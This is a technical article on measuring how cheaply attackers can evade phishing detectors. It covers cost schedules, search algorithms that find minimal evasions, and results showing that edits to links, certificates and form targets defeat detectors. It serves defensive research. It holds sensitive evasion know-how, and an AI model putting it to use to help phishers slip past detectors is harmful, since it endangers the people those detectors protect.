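Ranks are the easiest unit to defend because most people who know the field would agree that an extra bulletproof server costs more than an extra hashtag, even if they couldn't price either. Ranks are enough to show which features deserve attention and to identify a detector that relies entirely on features that are cheap to change. They can't show whether one expensive change costs more than several cheap ones, because ranks can't be added.

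Chen and colleagues had to give the grades numerical weights before they could calculate a total cost, and they tried four sets.

| Set | Negligible | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | ∞ |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | ∞ |

Suppose an attacker can evade the detector with three negligible changes or one medium change, all of the same size. The three negligible changes cost 3 under every set of weights. The medium change costs more under the first set (4), the same under the second (3) and less under the other two (2). The lower-cost option therefore depends on the set, even though all four follow the same ranking. A high-cost change is impossible under three of the sets, but under the second it costs no more than a medium one. An analyst who starts from ranks should therefore try several sets of weights and report any result that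 depends on which one is used.

Time is a natural unit for phishing because campaigns are short. Allagan and colleagues cite research in which the median campaign lasted under 21 hours and 95% ended within 72 hours. A change that takes a month can't help such a campaign unless the phisher started preparing earlier. Using time also means the analyst doesn't have to look up criminal prices.

Delays, unlike costs, add up only when one has to follow another. A phisher who needs an older domain and more traffic can wait for both at once, so two 30-day waits may take 30 days in total. When waits overlap, the total delay is the longest wait.

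Allagan and colleagues add their costs, although they base them on time. Their scale also isn't proportional to time, since a day's work costs 1 and several weeks of build-up cost 4. It is closer to a ranking with gaps they chose, and they say their main conclusions depend on the order of the costs rather than the exact sizes. The scale doesn't suit registration length. They put it in a middle group of changes that take days to weeks, at a cost of 3 per step, but a holder can extend a registration in minutes. The obstacle is the fee, which a scale based on time can't express.

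Costs in dollars can be added up and compared with what the attacker stands to gain. For a card-fraud detector, Kireev and colleagues assume that changing the apparent type of device costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a different type of payment card $20. The card figure comes from prices on US darknet markets at the time. For a detector of bad loan applications, they assume $10 for a new SIM card, $100 for temporary changes to official documents and $1,000 for forged or permanent changes.

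A cost estimate in dollars can also include the risk of detection. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting this risk from the attacker's gain as an expected loss. If a change adds a 10% chance of losing a $500 payment, it costs the attacker $50 on average, in addition to its price.

Some costs depend on the starting value as well as the size of the change. Kireev and colleagues model a practice known as credit piggybacking, in which someone with a poor credit score pays a person with a good one to share their credit. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1, that each deal moves the buyer halfway to a perfect score and that a deal costs $10,000. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

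10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)) dollars.

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, an increase only a fifth as large, so a single price per point would be wrong for at least one of them. The cost of increasing domain age is also uneven, because the fee jumps whenever a registration comes up for renewal.

The main danger of estimating costs in dollars is that a guess looks like a measurement. Kireev and colleagues say which figures come from markets and which they chose "for the sake of an example", including the $1,000 and the $10,000, but readers can easily copy a table of prices without those labels. The accuracy an analyst needs depends on the sum at stake. In the card-fraud tests, the average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model, so a $20 error could change whether fraud appears profitable, though it would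 hardly matter for a large loan.

For a phishing detector, the most useful table has separate columns for the money and the time that each feature change requires. The threat model can then include both a budget and a deadline, and the attacker can take only actions that meet both.

### Whether a low estimate is enough

Defenders rarely know what attackers pay. Kireev and colleagues argue that they don't need to know exactly, because a lower bound on the attacker's costs will do. Let c(x, x′) be the real cost of turning a page x into a modified page x′, and let ĉ(x, x′) be the defender's estimate. Suppose the estimate is never higher than the real cost:

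ĉ(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′) for every possible x′.

If the defender never overestimates a cost, any page that an attacker can afford with a budget B has an estimated cost of B or less. So if the defender checks every modified page with an estimated cost of B or less and none passes the detector, the attacker can't afford a page that does.

The argument is correct, but it requires that the defender not overestimate the cost of any possible page, and one mistake can break it. Say a phisher with $50 has three ways past a detector. The defender estimates that they cost $60, $120 and $100, and concludes that the detector is safe. The first two really cost $90 and $150, so those estimates are low enough. The third costs only $2, which the defender missed by overlooking hosting platforms. The phisher takes that route and evades the detector, even though the other two estimates were cautious.

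Overestimating the cost of a route matters only if it puts the route above the attacker's budget when the true cost is below it. Pricing the $150 route at $500, for example, wouldn't change the conclusion for an attacker with $50, since both figures exceed the budget. The worst case is overlooking a route entirely, which amounts to giving it an infinite cost. Pricing the known routes more carefully won't reveal the missing one.

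Setting every estimate very low makes the bound more likely to hold, but it also makes useful features look worthless. Kireev and colleagues tested the extreme case by blanking out every feature that the attacker could change. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.3% for Twitter bot detection, from 75.5% to 68.5% for card fraud, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for loans, where random guessing scores about 50%. The accuracy lost by setting estimates very low therefore depends on how much the changeable features contribute to the detector.

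The defender also has to estimate the attacker's budget and, unlike with costs, it is safer to guess too high. A detector trained to resist attackers with $10 may give little protection against one with $1,000, and Kireev and colleagues found that such an attacker could still make a high profit. They name the need to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains as the main limitation of their work, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that a defender needs only a lower bound on costs.

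*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a setting where underestimating costs can also do harm. It considers decisions such as loan approvals and university admissions, where honest people change their features too. A designer who thinks applicants can easily improve their features may set a high standard and expect good applicants to meet it. If improvement is in fact hard, many good applicants will be rejected.

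Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that any error in the relative costs of features can, in the worst case, make a classifier useless. For any two cost functions that weight the features differently, there is some data set on which every linear classifier that is perfect under one is no better than chance under the other. The theorem doesn't show how a real phishing detector would perform, because the data are constructed to produce this result and the detectors are often tree ensembles, which aren't linear. It also doesn't refute the lower-bound argument, which guarantees only that malicious pages won't get through and sets no limit on how many honest ones the detector will block.

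Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to choose a set of plausible cost functions and train the classifier to do as well as possible under the worst of them. An analyst can do something similar by recording a low and a high estimate for each entry, then using the low estimates to test whether an attacker could get through and the ranges to see which estimates are worth improving. Making every range very wide would defeat the purpose, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld likewise advise against using a larger set of cost functions than necessary.

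### Where cost schedules go wrong

The hosting-platform example shows the most common kind of mistake. An analyst thinks of the obvious way to change a feature, such as waiting for a domain to age, estimates its cost carefully, and doesn't look for a cheaper one. Asking a colleague who didn't build the detector to find the cheapest way to make the extractor return a given value can help avoid this. The analyst can also look at real items that already have that value and see how their owners got it.

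Another mistake is to estimate the costs of linked features as if each needed its own action. In the Twitter example, a spammer who moved all the servers into one country would lower GeoDist, CntCountry and CntContinent together, so adding up the separate costs would count the same move three times. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent, which is reasonable for an experiment but often impossible for a working detector.

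Adding up separate costs for features that an attacker can obtain together can hide an attack. One established domain may provide age, traffic and page rank at once, but Allagan and colleagues assign a cost of 8 to each, for a total of 24. Their search stops at 18, so it would miss any evasion that needs all three.

Links between features can also make an attack more expensive, as when an older domain comes with an address that doesn't resemble the brand. Ignoring such links makes the estimate too low, which is safe under the lower-bound argument, but counting one purchase three times makes it too high. The analyst can avoid both errors by pricing each action once and listing all the features it changes.

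These estimates also go out of date. Chen and colleagues base their grades for mentions and hashtags partly on a limit of 140 characters per tweet, which Twitter had already doubled in 2017. The darknet prices in Kireev and colleagues' schedule are several years old. Each estimate should have a date and a source so that later readers can tell which ones to check.

Language models are a reason to check how much effort it takes to write phishing pages. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models generate imitations of login pages for four well-known brands, then tested whether the pages captured and stored a password. Across all the models, 38.7% of the pages that displayed properly also worked, compared with 57.8% of 64 phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use. Three models did better than the kits, at 70.9% to 89.7%.

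At the average success rate, an attacker would need about 2.6 attempts for each working page. Multiplying that by a model's price per attempt gives the cost of a working page, which would be about $2.60 if each attempt cost $1. Ji and colleagues compare the pages with kits on appearance, structure and function but not on price, so the success rates don't show whether language models have made pages cheaper. They also left out hosting, domains and editing by hand, and studied how models make a page rather than how they rewrite one until it passes a detector.

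The evidence on rewriting shows how it affects detection but not what it costs. The review *SoK* (2025) compares several ways of rewording phishing text and finds that unrestricted rewriting by a language model can defeat detectors that rely on particular wording. Changing only the model that wrote the text also changed detection rates significantly, though some detectors did better and others worse.

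Cheaper writing would make little difference to a schedule based on ranks or days, since page edits are already in the lowest group. It would matter more in a schedule based on dollars, for an attacker who wants hundreds of different pages. Such an attacker can save money by copying one design, but defenders can then recognise that design. If writing became cheap enough, the attacker could afford a new design for every page.

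## Putting costs into the attack model and finding the cheapest evasion

A cost schedule lists the cost of each change on its own, but an attacker can usually combine changes in many ways. To find the cheapest successful combination, an analyst needs a rule for calculating what a combination costs and a method for searching them. With only three features, the analyst can check every combination by hand.

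### A detector with three features

Suppose links, certificate and age can each be −1 (suspicious) or +1 (legitimate), and the detector computes

score = 3 × links + 3 × certificate + 5 × age + 2.

A page passes if its score is positive. The table starts from a phishing page with all three features at −1 and lists the changes the phisher could make. Improving the links costs 2, and so does improving the certificate. The last two columns show the total cost when improving the age costs 8 and when it costs 3.

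| Features changed to +1 | Score | Passes | Changes | Cost if age costs 8 | Cost if age costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Links | −3 | No | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Certificate | −3 | No | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Age | +1 | Yes | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Links and certificate | +3 | Yes | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Links and age | +7 | Yes | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Certificate and age | +7 | Yes | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| All three | +13 | Yes | 3 | 12 | 7 |

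The phisher's cheapest evasion is to alter the links and the certificate, for a total cost of 4. An analyst who counts changes would instead expect the phisher to alter the age, which takes only one change but costs 8. Declaring age immutable makes no difference here, because the cheapest evasion doesn't alter it.

Now suppose the phisher can't change the certificate, perhaps because the detector only accepts certificates whose issuer has checked a company's identity. The cheapest remaining evasion is to change the age, at a cost of 8. Declaring age immutable had no effect when the phisher could change the certificate, but now it makes the minimum cost infinite, because better links alone leave the page at −3.

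The price of 8 could also be wrong. If the phisher can get an old domain for 3, the minimum is 3 whether or not the certificate can change. An analyst who treated age as immutable would report 4 if the certificate can change and infinity if it can't. Reporting 4 is a small error, but reporting infinity makes an evasion that costs 3 look impossible.

### Ways of writing down the cost

The example adds up a price for each changed feature. Lowd and Meek's cost function does the same with a weight for each feature:

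c(x, x′) = a₁|x₁ − x′₁| + a₂|x₂ − x′₂| + …

Moving a feature from −1 to +1 is a change of size 2, so weights of 1, 1 and 4 give costs of 2, 2 and 8. A weighted sum can give age a higher cost than links, but it assigns the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it.

Chen and colleagues fix this by giving each feature one weight for increases and another for decreases:

c(x, x′) = Σ wⱼ × (increase in feature j) + Σ w′ⱼ × (decrease in feature j).

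For domain age, w would be high and w′ low. Kireev and colleagues also let the weights depend on the starting item, so they can differ between a phisher who starts with a hacked old website and one who starts with a new domain.

For training detectors, Chen and colleagues use a simpler model that gives each feature a permitted range, [xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ]. The range is wide for features that are easy to change and narrow for those that are hard to change. It can also depend on the item. In one of their examples, the attacker can't change harmless items, can only raise the feature on items that the model scores above 0.9 as malicious, and can move it by 10% in either direction on other malicious items.

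Separate ranges keep the calculations simple but don't limit the total change. If an attacker may change each of 20 features a little, changing all 20 is treated as no more expensive than changing one. Kireev and colleagues reject separate ranges for this reason.

In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) describe the attacker with a budget and a list of rules, each with a cost. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) defines each rule by a condition on the feature's current value, a range of amounts the attacker may add, and a cost. The attacker can apply the rules in any order, as often as the budget allows. In one example, a rule lets the attacker lower the first feature by up to 1 at a cost of 5 if its value is between 0 and 10. Applying the rule once can turn the item (6, 8) into (5, 8), which changes the label.

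Under each rule, any change within the rule's range costs the same, so costs rise in steps. This suits registration fees. If a rule adds up to 365 days of age for $10, then 180 days cost $10 and 540 days cost $20, as in the stockpile calculation. With a weighted sum, 540 days would cost three times as much as 180. The attacker can't change a feature that no rule covers.

Chen and colleagues' claim that their ranges can express as much as these rules seems too strong. If two rules cost 5 each and the budget is 5, the attacker can change either feature but not both, which separate ranges for the two features can't express.

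*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is a version of the item that the attacker could produce, and each arrow is an action that turns one version into another at a stated cost. The cost of getting from x to x′ is the total cost of the cheapest path between them. If no path exists, the change is impossible.

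One arrow can change several features, so an analyst can enter the purchase of an established domain as a single action that improves age, traffic and page rank together, and count its cost once. The table shows which facts about domain age each model can represent.

| Fact | Weighted sum | Two weights per feature | Ranges | Priced rules | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older domain costs more than a link edit | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
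| An older domain costs more than a younger one | No | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Fees jump at each renewal | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Money spent on one feature is gone for the others | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One purchase changes several features | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The graph is the most flexible option, but someone still has to supply realistic costs. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate it with a simple Twitter-bot detector that uses an account's age in days and its number of replies. Each arrow changes one of these features by 1, at a cost of 1. Making an account three days older therefore costs the same as making it three days younger or adding three replies. These costs keep the example simple, but in a real analysis they would repeat the mistake of a norm bound.

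For most detectors, a sensible compromise is to start with two weights per feature and add separate actions for purchases that change several features at once.

### What the attacker stands to gain

A cost limit is the simplest way to use any of these formulas. The attacker takes an evasion only if c(x, x′) ≤ B, where B is the budget. Kireev and colleagues point out that a single budget for every item ignores how much each item is worth. They define the attacker's utility as gain minus cost,

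u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum profit τ.

If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as giving each item its own budget of g − τ. A fraudster who wants at least $10 of profit could spend up to $190 to get a $200 payment through, and up to $1,990 for a $2,000 payment. A test that gives every payment a $100 budget would understate the fraudster's budget by $90 for the smaller payment and $1,890 for the larger one.

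Kireev and colleagues assume a constant gain in their main experiments and report that dropping this assumption made little difference. The assumption could matter more in phishing, where some changes make a page less convincing. Suppose a page would earn $100. The phisher can get it past the detector by moving it to an old domain with an unrelated name for $10, or by making other changes that cost $30 and keep the convincing address. If the unrelated name halves the earnings, the profit is $40 with the old domain and $70 with the other changes, so the phisher would choose the more expensive evasion.

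The lowest cost is still useful to the defender because nobody can evade the detector for less, but it doesn't predict which evasion a profit-seeking attacker will choose.

### Costs derived automatically from data

Pricing features by hand takes work, and the prices for a loan application are no use for a phishing page. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, replace them with a measure that a program can calculate for any table of data. It has two parts:

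- the largest scaled change, max |δᵢ| / Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the width of feature i's range
- the number of features changed.

The scaled change applies only to features with an order, such as a length or a count, while the number of changes also includes categorical features. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the scaled change as a proxy for how much effort the attacker puts into any one feature, and the number of changes as a proxy for how many kinds of effort the attack needs.

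CaFA first searches the training data for relations between features that hold for real items. For example, a page on which every link is empty can't have 20% of its links going to other sites. It then adjusts the features in whichever direction increases the detector's error, while keeping the largest scaled change under a cap. To change fewer features, it repeatedly freezes the one that contributes least and reruns the attack on the rest. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the result to satisfy the relations found in the training data.

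This saves the analyst from guessing prices, but the measure does not reflect the money or time a change takes, or the direction of the change. In the main experiments, the cap was one thirtieth of each feature's range. If the domains in a data set were between 0 and 30 years old, the attacker could add one year of age. If the number of links ran from 0 to 60, the attacker could add or remove two links. Both changes count as equally large. Removing every domain older than 15 years from the data would halve the permitted ageing, even though the attacker's costs would not change.

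Counting the changes doesn't solve this problem. If an analyst entered the three features of the earlier example as categories, the count would be the only measure that applied, and changing the age would require the fewest changes.

The measure looks more reasonable on the phishing data that Ben-Tov and colleagues used. All ten features came from the page's address and HTML, so domain age was not among them. They also tried the attack on real pages by editing 11 phishing pages by hand to follow CaFA's output, and up to about 55% of the edited pages evaded their detector. They noticed that a small change to the address took only a few characters, whereas a drastic one might have required a new domain. The cap happened to keep the changes small enough to avoid that expense.

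CaFA also relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each feature affects the model's error, so it works on neural networks but not on tree ensembles. It could give a quick first estimate for a neural detector that uses only surface features. If the detector also uses domain age, the analyst needs to manually set the cost of changing at least that feature.

### Separate limits for money and time

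Because waits can overlap while money adds up, it is better to give the attacker a budget B and a deadline D than a single limit. For a set of actions A, the two conditions are

sum of the prices in A ≤ B

longest chain of waits in A ≤ D.

A chain is a series of actions that must happen in order. If a phisher has to age a domain for 180 days before they can spend 30 days building up traffic, the chain takes 210 days. The analyst therefore has to record which actions depend on others.

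An attack model needs separate limits on money and time even if it converts days into dollars. Suppose an attacker can either buy an old domain for $200 with a two-day delay, or register a new one for $10 and wait 180 days. At r dollars per day, the combined costs are 200 + 2r and 10 + 180r, so buying is cheaper only if r is above about $1.07.

A phisher with $500 and a week has to buy an aged domain, while one with $20 and a year has to register a new domain and wait. No single exchange rate between money and time gives the right answer for both, but giving each phisher a separate budget and deadline in the model gives the right answer in both cases.

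Allagan and colleagues include time in their cost units. They also define a strict cost schedule, in which the attacker can raise an infrastructure feature from suspicious to neutral, but making it look fully legitimate has an infinite cost. This represents a campaign too short to build up a domain's age, traffic or reputation. An analyst who wanted to test a more patient attacker would have to write another schedule.

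When time and money have separate limits, the attacker can use the same schedule for every deadline. If all the waits can start on the first day, the attacker meets a deadline D as long as no single action takes longer than D. The analyst can therefore remove the actions that take longer than D and find the cheapest combination of the rest. When one action has to follow another, the analyst can enter the pair as a single action, adding their prices and their delays.

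In the example with the two domains, the cheapest old domain costs $200 under a one-week deadline and $10 under a six-month one. Under a one-day deadline, the phisher can't get one by either route. Repeating the search for a few deadlines shows how much protection comes from the price of a change and how much from the delay. The deadline should run from the day the attacker starts preparing, since an attacker with a stockpile has already waited.

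### Uniform-cost search

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Thirty features with three values each, as in Allagan and colleagues' data, give about 206 trillion possible pages. Uniform-cost search avoids most of them by testing pages in order of cost:

1. Put the original page in a queue with a cost of 0.
2. Take out the page with the lowest total cost. Skip it if the search has already tested a page with the same features.
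3. If the page passes the detector, stop. Its cost is the minimum.
4. Otherwise, list every page that one more allowed change would produce. Add the price of that change to the total, and put each page that is within the budget in the queue.
5. Return to step 2. If the queue is empty, the attacker can't evade the detector within the budget.

In the three-feature example with age at a cost of 8, the search first tests the original page, which fails. It then queues the three single changes, with links at 2, certificate at 2 and age at 8. Changing only the links fails, and so does changing only the certificate. After these two tests, the queue also holds the combination of links and certificate at 4, and the two combinations of age with one other feature at 10 each. The search next tests the page with both links and certificate changed, which passes, so it stops after testing four of the eight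 pages.

The page with only its age changed would also have passed, and it entered the queue earlier. A search that stopped as soon as a successful page entered the queue would have returned a cost of 8 instead of 4. Waiting until a successful page reaches the front guarantees the minimum cost, because the search has already tested everything cheaper. Further changes can't reduce the total as long as no change has a negative cost.

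The search order has to depend on the total cost so far. The summary of search methods in Kulynych and colleagues' paper lists only the cost of the latest change, so a program that followed it literally would not be guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion.

Kulynych and colleagues warn that uniform-cost search could take 36 years on their Twitter example, assuming up to 30 steps in each feature and a nanosecond per test. Their figure counts 4³⁰ sequences of edits, many of which lead to the same account. If each of the two features can move at most 30 steps up or down, only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts are possible, and a search that skips repeats would finish almost immediately. They are right about the general problem, though, since ten such features would give about 7 × 10¹⁷ accounts.

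The search time depends mainly on the cost of the cheapest evasion, because the search has to rule out every cheaper combination of changes first. Allagan and colleagues report a median of 0.3 seconds per page with all 30 features, which is low because many pages had cheap evasions.

The analyst also needs to limit which values to try for features such as age in days. Kireev and colleagues use a grid, and say a coarse grid is faster but may miss a cheaper evasion between its points. For a tree ensemble, the analyst can place the points just past the thresholds in the trees. If a detector only tests whether a domain is younger than 32 or 180 days, the analyst can skip 90 because it gives the same test results as 32.

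A related method, A*, can save time by estimating each page's remaining cost. It takes out the page with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. A* still guarantees the minimum cost if the estimate is never too high. In the three-feature example, no change yields more than 3 points per unit of cost, and the original page needs more than 9 points, so 3 is a safe estimate of its remaining cost.

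Kulynych and colleagues show how to get such estimates from research on norm bounds. They let the features take any value, even an impossible one, and calculate the shortest distance to a page that passes. Restricting the attacker to real pages cannot shorten that distance. The method can weight features differently, but it assumes that each change costs exactly its weighted distance. A purchase that improves three features for the price of one could make the estimate too high and remove the guarantee. Kireev and colleagues also test a version of A*, but they use the detector's confidence as the estimate, which gives no guarantee either.

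### Greedy search

Greedy search chooses the change that looks best at the moment and never goes back. At each step, Kireev and colleagues choose the change with the highest value of

(score after the change − score before it) / price of the change,

where a higher score means the item looks more legitimate. They keep only one candidate at a time. Keeping 10 or 100 gave the same success rates to within a percentage point on their card-fraud data, but took longer.

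Greedy search works in the three-feature example when the phisher can change everything. Changing the links or the certificate gains 3 points per unit of cost, while changing the age gains only 1.25, so the search picks the first two and finds the minimum cost of 4. If the certificate can't be changed, the search still starts with the links, but that only brings the score to −3, so it has to change the age as well, for a total cost of 10. Changing the age alone would have been enough, at a cost of 8.

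An analyst can catch this mistake by undoing each change in turn and checking whether the page still passes. That would remove the unnecessary link edit, but it wouldn't find the cheapest evasion if that evasion used entirely different features.

When Kireev and colleagues compared greedy search with uniform-cost search, the median greedy evasion cost no more than the minimum, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum and a few evasions cost more than 100 times the minimum. Greedy search can have extra difficulty with tree ensembles because their scores change in jumps. Two changes may succeed together even though neither affects the score alone, in which case the score does not guide a greedy search toward either.

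If greedy search finds an evasion that costs 10, the minimum cost is 10 or less, which is good evidence of a weakness. Failing to find an evasion within a budget is poor evidence that the detector is robust. For example, with the certificate fixed and a budget of 9, greedy search would fail on a page that the phisher could get past the detector at a cost of 8.

### Mixed-integer programming for tree ensembles

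An analyst who has the full model can find the exact minimum another way. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver then looks for the solution with the lowest cost.

1. For each test in the trees, such as "age below 180 days", create a variable p that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false.
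2. Make tests on the same feature agree. A domain younger than 32 days is also younger than 180, so p₃₂ ≤ p₁₈₀.
3. For each leaf, the end of a branch, create a variable that is 1 if the page ends up there. The leaf variables of each tree must add up to 1.
4. Connect the leaves to the tests. A leaf on the "true" side of a test can be 1 only if the test's variable is 1, and a leaf on the "false" side only if it is 0.
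5. Add up the values of the chosen leaves, and require the total to be on the legitimate side of the cut-off.
6. Ask the solver to minimise the cost.

The cost has to be a linear formula, but it can still rise in steps. Suppose a new domain costs 3 to age past 32 days and 8 to age past 180. The formula is

cost of age = 3 × (1 − p₃₂) + 5 × (1 − p₁₈₀).

A domain less than 32 days old costs 0, one at least 32 but less than 180 days old costs 3, and one at least 180 days old costs 3 + 5 = 8. Kantchelian and colleagues mostly measure distances, but they also allow a different cost for changing each feature. Chen and colleagues use the same method with separate weights for increases and decreases.

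An analyst can also add variables for actions. Let z be 1 if the phisher buys an established domain, and let q be 1 if the page has little traffic. If the purchase is the only way to improve either feature, the conditions 1 − p₁₈₀ ≤ z and 1 − q ≤ z allow an old domain or high traffic only when z is 1. The price then appears in the formula once, as price × z, instead of once per feature. If the phisher could also wait for the domain to age, the analyst can add a variable y for waiting and change the age condition to 1 − p₁₈₀ ≤ z + y.

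If the solver finishes, its answer is the true minimum for the given model and costs. If it reports that no solution exists, the attacker has no evasion using the listed changes. But finishing can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any input that a tree ensemble puts on the chosen side of its cut-off is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They found the running times acceptable for common models, while Chen and colleagues say that finding a single evasion can take up to an hour, depending on model size.

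| Method | What the analyst needs | Guarantees the minimum? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | The detector's labels | Yes, up to the budget | Slow when evasion is expensive |
| A* | Labels and an estimate of the remaining cost | Only if the estimate is never too high | Safe estimates can be hard to find |
| Greedy search | The detector's scores | No | Can miss cheaper evasions |
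| Mixed-integer programming | The complete tree ensemble | Yes, if the solver finishes | Can be slow for large models |

For a detector with a few dozen coarse features, uniform-cost search is the easiest exact method to run and check. Mixed-integer programming suits larger tree ensembles with many thresholds. Greedy search is useful when the exact methods take too long, provided the analyst reports its costs as upper limits on the minimum. All three methods consider only the actions that the analyst included in the schedule.

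### Measuring a whole detector

Allagan and colleagues combine the results for individual pages into three main measures. The minimal evasion cost of a detected page x is

MEC(x) = the lowest C(x → x′) for which x′ passes the detector,

where C is the total cost of the changes. It is infinite if no allowed combination works. In their results, an infinite cost strictly means that the search found nothing for 18 or less.

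The survival rate is the share of detected phishing pages that an attacker can't get through with a budget of B:

S(B) = share of detected pages with MEC(x) > B.

In an example with ten detected pages, four have a minimal evasion cost of 2, two have a cost of 4, one has a cost of 8, and three have no successful evasion. The survival rate is 60% at a budget of 2, 40% at 4 and 30% at 8.

The median cost may not reflect an improvement in the defence, because Allagan and colleagues calculate it only for pages with a finite cost. In this example their median is 2, while the median of all ten pages is 4. If a defence blocks the three evasions that cost 4 or 8, the survival rate at a budget of 8 doubles from 30% to 60%, but the median for the remaining evasions is still 2. An analyst should therefore report the survival rate alongside the median. Allagan and colleagues also average the survival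 rate over budgets from 0 to 18, but this single number doesn't show the budget at which pages start to get through.

All these measures leave out phishing pages that the detector already missed. If it catches 900 of 1,000 pages and has a survival rate of 50%, it stops 450 of the 1,000 once attackers adapt. A detector that catches fewer pages could have a higher survival rate and still stop fewer overall.

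The third measure shows whether attackers rely on the same few features. It counts the edits in the cheapest evasion of each page, and then calculates

top-three share = edits to the three most often edited features / all edits.

If the seven evasions in the ten-page example contain four edits to links, two to certificates, two to forms and one to age, the three most-edited features account for 8/9 of the edits, or 89%. A high share suggests that a defender should look at those features first. The share also depends on how many features the detector uses. Edits spread evenly over 30 features would give 10%, while a detector with only three features would always give 100%.

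A page can have several equally cheap evasions, and the share can depend on which one the search returns. Allagan and colleagues checked this by breaking ties in ten random orders, and the share hardly changed. The count also treats a link edit and a purchased domain as one edit each, so it shows which features change but not how much the attacker spends on them.

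## What cost-weighted tests show about phishing detectors

A detector can classify more than nine out of ten websites correctly and still be easy to evade. Allagan and colleagues trained four phishing detectors with accuracies between 93% and 97%, then used uniform-cost search to find the lowest-cost ways to evade each one. The median cost was 2 for all four detectors, equal to one full change to a feature such as the page's links.

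According to these figures, phishers rarely need an old domain. How far this result applies to other detectors depends on the prices used, an old data set, and a mathematical claim that is weaker than it sounds.

### How the test worked

Allagan and colleagues trained the detectors on three quarters of their 11,055 websites and kept 2,764 for testing, of which 1,225 were phishing sites. One detector used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the three-feature example did. The other three were tree ensembles. One was a random forest and two were gradient-boosted models, one built with the XGBoost software package.

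They tested all four detectors on the same 300 phishing pages, drawn at random from those that all four had caught. This selection doesn't seem to have skewed the results. On each detector's own full set of caught pages, the median was also 2, and the edits concentrated on three features to almost the same degree.

| Group | Examples | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, form destination, hyphens in the domain name, certificate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
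| Middle | Registration length, presence in Google's index | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, traffic, DNS record, page rank | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The strict schedule differs only in the last row, where it allows the step from −1 to 0 but no change to +1. Under the main schedule, the search limit of 18 would be enough for two full infrastructure upgrades and one surface change.

Some of these costs don't include side effects. For example, removing a hyphen from the domain name counts as a surface change, but the phisher has to register a different domain, and a newly registered domain has an age of zero.

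### What the cheapest evasions looked like

The table gives the results for all thirty features under the main schedule. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random phishing page as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUC | Phishing pages caught | Median cost | Middle half of costs | Top-three share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
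| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 0.979 | 90.0% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 0.993 | 91.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 0.990 | 93.2% | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 0.995 | 95.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

The search found an evasion for every page. With a budget of 2, an attacker could get between 72% and 78% of the pages through, depending on the detector. With a budget of 4, the figure was 97% or 98%.

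Allagan and colleagues also tested a greedy attacker who could submit only 50 queries to the detector. At a budget of 2, that attacker's success rate was at most 8 percentage points lower. Limiting queries this way would barely hinder an attacker, although an attacker who gets no verdicts at all is much worse off.

Across both schedules, three features accounted for 78% to 98% of the edits. For the gradient-boosted model, these were the page's links, its certificate and the destination of its forms. The strict schedule had little effect on the results for the full feature set, because few of the lowest-cost evasions under the other schedule had changed an infrastructure feature.

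### A detector built mostly on infrastructure

An obvious response is to drop the features that are easy to edit. When Allagan and colleagues tried a set of eight features that favours infrastructure but keeps the certificate, accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%. XGBoost's error rate rose from 3.5% to 9.6%, or from about 97 to about 265 wrong verdicts on the 2,764 test sites.

Under the main schedule, the defender gained almost nothing. The median cost was still 2, and at least 97% of the evasions began with the certificate, a low-cost feature that was enough to undo the benefit of the others.

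Here the strict schedule stopped between 17% and 19% of the pages from getting past the tree ensembles, while every page could still get past logistic regression. The blocked pages had been caught on other grounds and already had the best certificate value, so their operators had no low-cost improvement left to make. Where evasion was still possible, the median cost was still 2.

The 17% to 19% share is based on the assumption that no phisher can make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate. But a phisher can do this for domain age by buying an old domain or putting the page on a hosting platform, so the real share is probably lower.

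Removing the infrastructure features instead gave worse results for both accuracy and evasion cost. With seven surface features, accuracy was only 86% or 87%, and the median evasion cost was 1. So the infrastructure features add something to the full detector, even though attackers seldom change them.

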